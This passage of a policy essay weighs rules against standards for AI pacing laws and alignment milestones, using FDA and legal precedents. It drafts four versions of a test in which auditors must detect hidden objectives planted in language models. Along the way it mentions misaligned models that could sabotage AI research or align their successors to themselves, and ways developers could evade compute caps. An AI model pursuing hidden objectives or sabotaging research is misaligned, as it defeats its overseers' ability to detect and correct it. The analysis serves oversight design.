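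The waits achieve little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Delaying a single training run achieves even less, because researchers keep finding better methods and can use them when the run starts. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that such a delay could also produce a sudden jump in capabilities once somebody approves the run.

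The waits are all much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wanted. The cap might provide one year, but Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable.

These figures are uncertain. Lifland gives medians from wide distributions, and the estimate for the 60–90 day wait generously assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Other assumptions matter more. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is slow to learn which experiments are valuable. With no legal limit, this variant moved the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a longer delay than any in the table. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is July 2027. If that is right and Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027,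 most of its measures would start a year too late.

Some evidence suggests that a cap would hit an important input. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below 50% once one allows for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

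labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If labour stayed the same and a company cut its research compute from 64% of the total to 15%, progress would continue at (15/64)^0.45, or 52%, of its former speed. Progress would probably slow further, because the AIs doing research also run on that compute.

But a cap written as a percentage weakens as the company's total computing power grows. At growth of about 180% a year, the figure in ronbodkin's model, the total would reach 4.3 times its original size in roughly 17 months. 15% of the new total would then equal 64% of the old one, so the company would be doing as much research as before the cap began, though still less than it would without the cap. Westover suggests avoiding this problem by limiting research to 10% of what companies were spending on computing power at the end of 2026.

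elifland and romeo judge caps to be about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows development immediately. A delay has more effect later, when AI is doing most of the research, and it also postpones the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage that research or align its successor to itself.

### A standard inside each rule

The length of Amodei's waiting period, sixty days, is a rule that anyone can apply. But the wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", which is a standard. A developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements and arguing that none was significant.

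Whether a new model has to wait can depend on which earlier model the law compares it with. Suppose "significantly" means 20% better on some agreed index, and each new model is 15% better than the one before. If the law compares each model with its predecessor, no model ever has to wait, even though the fifth is twice as capable as the starting point (1.15^5 = 2.01). If the law compares each model with the last one that completed a wait, the second new model is 32% better and has to wait.

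annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, drafts the rule in the second way. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. During training a developer would regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of its weights. The clock would start when the fingerprint arrived, which leaves little room to argue about dates. Until it ran out, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would pay a penalty, and the auditor could release a named checkpoint early in an emergency.

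The trigger in this draft is still "substantially more capable", and no safety test result would automatically extend the waiting period. A developer could find serious misalignment on the first day and lawfully start using the model when the period ended, unless another law prohibited it.

The cap on research also depends on a vague term. Larsen and Dean count any computing power used for work that helps make AI more capable, even if that work also improves safety, and they concede that this is hard to define precisely. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, would make it both safer and more useful.

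The AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid some of these arguments. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code it must publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5% for private research on capabilities. An auditor wouldn't need to decide whether each published project was really about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost of work that benefited its rivals. But the company might keep its best methods out of its safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant to its real models.

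### Loopholes in the accounts

A cap depends on the company accurately accounting for its computing power. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log and classify every job and publish a summary about every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. In supplements published under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) list seven ways to defeat the basic version. They worry most about research that a company classifies as something else and research done on computers outside the accounts. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because staff who want more computing power have a reason to interpret the categories generously.

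A developer could evade the limits by buying training data that another firm had generated with a newer model, or by training on its own customers' conversations. It could also get around a delay on its own models by using a rival's latest one. The AI Futures Project would have companies stop using both outside AI-generated data and customer data.

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even against a company trying to cheat. If this means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the law allowed.

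Their proposed summary would also describe around 30 projects outside capabilities research, sampled at random in proportion to the computing power they used. If 10% of that computing power went to disguised capabilities research, the sample would have a 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%, chance of including some of it. At 2%, the chance would be 45%. Somebody would still have to recognise the disguised project from its description.

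Waiting periods depend on the same accounts. A company could observe the waiting period on the computers an auditor can see and break it on others, so Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for pacing needs a verified record of where the computing power goes. That includes proposals based on risk assessment, because a regulator that refuses permission to train a model must be able to check that no training is happening.

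Cheating on a cap would leave evidence. The AI Futures Project admits that a company might bribe officials to overlook hidden research, but expects such corruption to be easier to catch than a biased judgement about a safety case. A cap would also apply equally to every company.

### Objections to both sides

Fixed limits don't depend on how dangerous a particular model is, so a cap would slow a company with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one. The AI Futures Project also concedes that most of the extra time gained from a constant cap comes while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI could do more of the alignment research.

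What other countries do limits both approaches. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so an American law alone could not safely provide much more time than that. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Amodei puts more hope in careful domestic work.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack things nobody has proposed and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

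Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more concerned about who sets the pace. Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's doubt about letting the industry police itself applies especially to a standard, because a company that helps decide what "adequate" means can define it in its own favour. But fixed limits can also favour the leader. A cap that limited every company's research to the same share of its computing power would still let the largest company do the most research.

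### When a ban would end

Enforcing the limits in the autumn proposals requires no finding about alignment, but deciding whether to lift them raises the question again. A temporary limit can expire, which is easy to apply but happens whether or not alignment has improved. A domestic cap might end even sooner, because the AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to become dominant.

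The conditions proposed for ending a lasting ban are standards. Westover wants an international ban "until we have a science of how to safely build powerful AI". The 2025 statement on superintelligence requires a "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. The public support condition would be fairly easy to turn into a rule, because a legislature could hold a vote.

A drafter could try to do the same for scientific consensus by naming a panel of 30 scientists and requiring 27 to agree. Four members could then keep the ban in place indefinitely. If the law required only 20 votes, the ban could end over the objections of ten experts who thought the project might kill everyone. The result would also depend on who chose the panel. Many of the best-informed scientists work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, but excluding them would leave the panel with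 less knowledge of how the systems work.

Even an honest panel would have to judge a kind of system that nobody was allowed to build. Its evidence would come from weaker models, from theory, and from how well people had predicted the behaviour of each new model so far. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasters access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes, and having them estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Abaluck wants to use the forecasts to trigger regulation, but they could also add to the panel's record of predictions and help show whether a science of risk assessment existed. If forecasts of fairly common incidents proved accurate, the panel would have some reason to trust the method, though less reason to trust its forecasts of a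 catastrophe that has never happened.

The two sides also disagree about what should happen if the evidence stays unclear. Under Amodei's approach, development would continue, because he believes AI can be built safely, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lifland would keep the development of existentially dangerous AI frozen until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

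An adjudicator might also have only one chance to apply a condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence. Courts can usually work out what a vague term means over many cases and correct an early mistake in a later one. But if a panel wrongly found a "broad scientific consensus" and a developer then built a superintelligent system that nobody could control, there would be no later case in which to correct the mistake.

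## How could the two forms be combined in one milestone?

A drafter can fix part of a milestone in advance and leave the rest to an adjudicator. Lawyers have several established ways of doing this. They differ in how much a person gains by meeting the fixed part and in who can reopen it.

### Minimums, safe harbours and presumptions

A milestone can use a rule to set a minimum and a standard to require more. California sets maximum speeds, and its "basic speed law" also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the weather, the traffic and the road. The second law covers someone driving at 50 mph in thick fog, even where the limit is higher, but drivers lose some certainty because they can break the law while keeping to the limit. A busy adjudicator may also start to treat meeting the minimum as sufficient.

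With a safe harbour, anyone who meets the rule counts as having met the standard, and anyone who doesn't can still try to meet the standard another way. American companies must register shares before selling them unless the sale involves no "public offering". Since that phrase is vague, the Securities and Exchange Commission published conditions in 1982 that are enough to qualify a sale for the exemption. They make it much easier to sell to "accredited" investors, who include people with a net worth above $1 million. The Commission has never adjusted that figure for inflation, and the share of households that count as accredited rose from about 2% in 1983 to about 18% in 2022. A safe harbour based on a fixed score on an alignment benchmark would probably go out of date much faster.

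A rebuttable presumption treats the result of a test as correct unless somebody proves otherwise. The EU's compute threshold and part of American merger law work this way. In 1963 the Supreme Court considered a merger that would have given one bank at least 30% of the market around Philadelphia. It held that such a merger should be presumed illegal unless the banks clearly showed that it would not harm competition. In 1990 a federal appeals court decided that companies did not need to show this so clearly. That weakened the presumption without changing any number, so a drafter who uses a presumption should also state how much evidence will overturn it.

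### Expiry dates and published decisions

A sunset date ends a rule unless somebody renews it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and in return commits to deadlines for its reviews. Congress must renew this arrangement every five years, which forces everyone to reconsider the deadlines and gives the companies a chance to bargain. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency consulted the industry, patients and others when it developed the current goals. A sunset can also bring a useful programme close to lapsing. The president signed the latest renewal on 30 September 2022, the day before the new period began.

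Published decisions can turn a standard into a clear and useful rule, but this can take years. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that after an arrest without a warrant, a judge must promptly decide whether the police had good grounds. Lower courts disagreed about what "promptly" meant. In 1991, 16 years later, the Court said that 48 hours would usually be soon enough, and that the government would have to justify any longer delay.

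The Supreme Court sometimes forbids lower courts to turn its standards into rules. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, argues that the Court should do this sparingly because it stops lower courts from helping to develop the law. The prohibition can prevent ill-fitting rules, but *Rules Against Rulification* also lists less experimentation, less transparency and only apparent uniformity among the effects. An alignment panel that insisted every case was unique could have the same problems. Its decisions would all cite the same word, "reliably", but applicants would learn little about what the word meant.

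### Agreeing the test before a drug trial

An escape clause lets someone set a rule aside in stated circumstances. The FDA's special protocol assessments include one. These assessments are a close precedent for alignment milestones because the work takes years and the test often relies on a proxy.

A company that wants to sell a new drug usually has to run large trials to show that the drug is safe and effective. It could spend years on a trial and then learn that the FDA wanted it to measure something else. To reduce that risk, the company can ask the FDA to agree to the trial's design beforehand. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) explains the procedure. The company normally meets with the FDA first, then submits a complete plan, including the statistical analysis. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. A written agreement covers the critical elements, such as who can enter the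 trial, the dose, the outcomes to measure and the analysis. Trials that have already begun are not eligible.

Once the trial starts, the agreement can change only if the company consents in writing or the director of the FDA's reviewing division identifies a "substantial scientific issue" that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. Such issues include data that cast doubt on the agreed outcome measure, new safety concerns, and a major change in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease. The FDA can also withdraw if the company's request contained false statements or left out important facts. If the company departs from the agreed plan, the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

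Before withdrawing, the division must send the company its reasons and offer a meeting, and it may consult outside experts. The company can have another meeting after the decision and then appeal to officials above the division.

The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, even if the company follows the plan exactly. The FDA still judges the whole application against the general legal standard for approving drugs. A company that can't reach an agreement may still run its trial and submit the results.

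The FDA has rarely used the escape clause. Its main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements from 1997 through 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1%. *Declaration of Curtis Rosebraugh* (2015), a court statement by a senior FDA official, gives a similar rate of ten in about 1,000, but for the previous seven years only. Companies still use the process, submitting 148 requests in the 2020 fiscal year, 107 in 2024 and 133 in 2025, though not every request leads to an agreement.

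At that rate, the clause reduces an agreement's value only slightly. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of earning £1 million by passing a fixed test, so its expected payment is £600,000. A 1% chance that the funder will cancel the test without compensation reduces this to £594,000. In a faster-moving field, the chance of cancellation might be 30%, reducing the expected payment to £420,000. An alignment funder may therefore need to offer compensation to make the promise attractive.

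### The fish-oil trial

The best-documented use of the clause concerned Vascepa, a fish-oil drug from the company Amarin. Amarin and the FDA agreed on a trial called ANCHOR, which would test whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. Triglycerides were a proxy for the risk of heart attacks and similar events. In 2011 Amarin reported that the drug had met the agreed measure.

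By 2013, however, other drugs had lowered triglycerides in three large trials of patients on statins without further reducing heart attacks and similar events. The largest trial had 25,673 patients. That October, an advisory committee voted 9–2 against approving Vascepa for this use until Amarin had finished another trial, which measured those events directly. The FDA then rescinded the agreement. Amarin's shares fell 15% in after-hours trading, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). The company asked the FDA to reconsider and appealed twice, but lost each time.

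Vascepa turned out to work. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approves Vascepa to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk* (2019) reports that the FDA approved it in December 2019 for certain high-risk patients with raised triglycerides. The evidence came from the direct trial, which had 8,179 patients, according to HCPLive's *FDA Approves Icosapent Ethyl as Adjunctive CV Risk Reduction Therapy* (2019). The FDA still had good reason to doubt the proxy in 2013, given similar evidence about the other drugs.

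New research could likewise discredit the hidden-objectives test while teams are halfway through their work, and an escape clause would let the funder respond.

One weakness of the clause is that "substantial scientific issue" is itself a standard. In comments on the draft guidance, BIO (2016), a biotechnology trade association, said a fuller description of the phrase was "crucial" for companies deciding whether to seek an agreement. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Special Protocol Rescissions Get U.S. Capitol, Venture Capital Attention* reports that investors lobbied for more transparency about rescissions, apparently because of one in 2013, and that a congressional committee wanted the FDA to justify them better. The clause also has no time limit. Amarin had finished its trial and reported success when the FDA rescinded their agreement, which put it in a position a little like Harrison's after the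 Board of Longitude asked for more than an accurate watch.

Informal advice gives companies less protection. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* describes how Biohaven discussed using a certain kind of evidence with the FDA in 2024, but the agency criticised that kind of evidence when it rejected the company's drug in 2025. Judgements can also change when officials leave. In 2026 the FDA withdrew its objection to a drug for Huntington's disease after the two officials who had raised it left, according to a report cited in RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

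### Would better prediction make the choice unnecessary?

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) predicts that technology will remove the need to choose between rules and standards by making possible a new form of law, the micro-directive. A legislature would state a general goal, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands covering every situation. For example, a driver might see a speed limit on the dashboard that a computer had calculated for that driver, road and weather. The driver would know exactly what to do, as with a rule, and the limit would fit the circumstances, as with a standard. Casey and Niblett think this would provide the benefits of both forms without the drawbacks of either.

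In *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, published by Law & Liberty, the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that computing power mainly strengthens the case for standards. The main disadvantage of standards is uncertainty, which shrinks as people get better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones. Standards could then still evolve case by case, but with less uncertainty.

A micro-directive is a very detailed rule by Kaplow's definition, because the driver receives its content before acting. The prediction is therefore about cost, and it depends on a clear goal and plenty of data. Traffic engineers have records of millions of crashes, but alignment panels have decided very few cases, and nobody has stated the goal of alignment precisely enough for a machine to work out all the commands.

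If a computer forecast how the panel would rule, a team could also game it by trying thousands of versions of its evidence until one got a favourable forecast. A more modest use would be to let teams request a few forecasts while planning their work, and leave the decision to the panel. Teams would get some of the notice that a rule provides, and the panel could still reject a wrong forecast.

### Four drafts of one milestone

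Before drafting the hidden-objectives test, it is worth checking that the test models have the behaviour their makers tried to plant. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 of the AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed.

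That could ruin a test. If a drafter planted objectives in ten of 20 models and the same proportion failed to take hold, four or five of the answers in the key would be wrong. Auditors who judged every model correctly would score only 15 or 16 and fail. The pure rule therefore includes a similar check:

> The applicant meets this milestone if its auditors correctly classify at least 18 of 20 test models as having, or not having, a hidden objective. The Organiser, who is independent of the applicant, makes the models from the base model in Schedule 1. For each model, the Organiser tosses a coin to decide whether to plant an objective, using a method in that Schedule. Before the test, the Organiser checks that each model with a planted objective shows it in more than half of its responses to the prompts in Schedule 2, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the base model does. The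 Organiser replaces any model that fails either condition. The auditors may use the tools in Schedule 3 for up to 40 hours per model. An applicant and its collaborators have one attempt between them.

Because of the coin toss, a team that labels every model suspect can't do better than guessing. Most of the drafting work would go into the three schedules.

The pure standard needs no schedules:

> The applicant meets this milestone if its auditors can reliably detect hidden objectives in the frontier models in use on the date of the decision. A panel of five independent experts decides by majority vote. It may consider any relevant evidence, and it publishes its reasons. If the vote is tied, the applicant has not met the milestone.

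Panels could read this wording very differently. Bernstein (2025) argues in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules* that broad standards written by the US Supreme Court often lead to inconsistent and unworkable results in lower courts. Using the same panel for every applicant would reduce this inconsistency.

The rule with an escape clause borrows several features from the FDA, but adds a time limit and compensation:

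> The applicant meets this milestone if it passes the test in the pure rule. Once the applicant has begun work, the funder may change or cancel the test only if the applicant agrees in writing or at least four of five independent experts find, from evidence published since the agreement, that passing no longer indicates an ability to detect hidden objectives in frontier models. The experts must first give the applicant their reasons and a hearing, and must decide within 60 days after the test. If the funder cancels the test because of their finding, it pays the applicant's reasonable costs so far and offers a new test within 90 days. A pass is void if the applicant obtained the test models in advance or gave the funder false information.

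The last draft uses the test as a minimum:

> The applicant meets this milestone only if (a) its auditors classify at least 16 of 20 models correctly in the test described in the pure rule, and (b) a panel of five independent experts finds, by majority vote, that the auditors can reliably detect hidden objectives in the frontier models in use on the date of the decision, including kinds of objective not in the test. Satisfying (a) is not enough to satisfy (b). The panel publishes its reasons. If the vote is tied, the applicant has not met the milestone.

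The minimum can be lower than 18 because the panel will also examine the team. A team that is right 90% of the time passes the test in 96% of attempts with a minimum of 16, compared with 68% with a minimum of 18. The panel has much more to decide than the vaccine committee, which had a detailed product profile.

### Three things that could go wrong

Suppose first that a laboratory trains its auditing system on thousands of models made by the methods in Schedule 1. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, auditing agent and evaluation framework, so plenty of similar practice material is already public. The laboratory scores 19 out of 20, but its system can't find objectives planted in other ways.

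The laboratory passes under the pure rule. A ban on practising with "similar" models might stop this, but somebody would have to judge what was similar. The escape clause doesn't help much, because the laboratory never obtained the actual test models and the experts can act only if new published evidence discredits the test. Under the other two drafts, the panel can refuse to pass the laboratory if it finds out how narrow the system's skill is.

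Next, suppose one expert withdraws because of a conflict of interest and the other four split evenly. Under the pure standard and the draft with a minimum, the applicant fails. Under the escape clause, cancelling the test takes four votes, so the test stands and an applicant with 18 correct answers passes. The pure rule has no panel to split, although the parties might still need an arbitrator if they disagreed about whether the Organiser followed the schedules.

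The number of votes required also matters when all five experts take part. If each expert independently has a 60% chance of voting to cancel the test, it would be cancelled 68% of the time if a simple majority is enough, but only 34% of the time if four votes are required.

Finally, suppose researchers discover hidden objectives that appear only when many copies of a model work together, and none of the test models has one. Under the pure rule, a team that can't detect them still passes, and an amendment would help only with later applicants. The escape clause lets four experts cancel the test, with compensation for the team. A panel applying the pure standard or the draft with a minimum can demand the new skill immediately, which may be unfair to a team that has spent two years on the old problem. The draft with a minimum could also exclude a team that was excellent at finding the new objectives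 but scored only 15 on the old test.

| Draft | A laboratory trains on the test | The panel splits two to two | A new kind of hidden objective is discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rule | It passes | No panel; the score decides | Teams that can't detect it still pass until someone amends the rule |
| Pure standard | It fails if the panel finds out how narrow its skill is | The applicant fails | The panel can require teams to detect it immediately |
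| Rule with escape clause | It passes unless it had the actual test models or new evidence discredits the test | The score decides | Four experts can cancel the test; the team gets its costs and a new test |
| Standard with numerical minimum | It meets the minimum, but the panel can refuse | The applicant fails, even with 20 out of 20 | The panel can require teams to detect it, but the old minimum still applies |

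### Which draft suits whom

The rule with an escape clause suits a funder that wants many teams to work on the same problem. The teams need to trust the target, and a wrong payment usually costs the funder only money. The compensation also discourages the funder from cancelling a test because it has lost interest. For a single small grant, the schedules would cost too much, and the pure standard would make more sense. A funder could also copy the FDA by making the agreed test optional. Teams that wanted certainty could ask for an agreed test, and the others could take their results to a panel.

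A regulator might require developers to use auditors who have met the milestone before they release a model. Wrongly passing an auditor could then endanger people who never agreed to the risk, so the standard with a numerical minimum is the better choice. It gives the regulator a clear reason to reject poor auditors and lets the panel reject those who have only learned the test. An auditor does not pass if the panel can't agree.

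The regulator must be willing to enforce the minimum. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) shows that when a state doesn't enforce a rule, people learn fairly clearly that it lacks the capacity to do so, and some may then break the law. When it doesn't enforce a standard, they learn less about its capacity, so they may keep complying. If a regulator accepted auditors who had scored 12, every developer could see that it wasn't enforcing the minimum. A regulator with few staff might therefore do better with a low minimum that it always enforces.

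A developer writing its own policy should use the pure rule, with an outside Organiser running the test. If the developer judged its own auditors under a standard, it could interpret "reliably" loosely when it was in a hurry to release a model. An escape clause could let it cancel an inconvenient test. Under the rule, anyone who saw the results could tell that 17 was a failure. The developer could still change the rule, so it should promise to apply changes only to models it has not begun training. It should also remain free to hold back a model when its auditors pass, which would give it discretion within a fixed limit.

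The same developer might want a different draft when a regulator is judging it. The developer would then be the applicant and would already have committed money to a training run, and the escape clause would protect it most if the regulator changed its mind.
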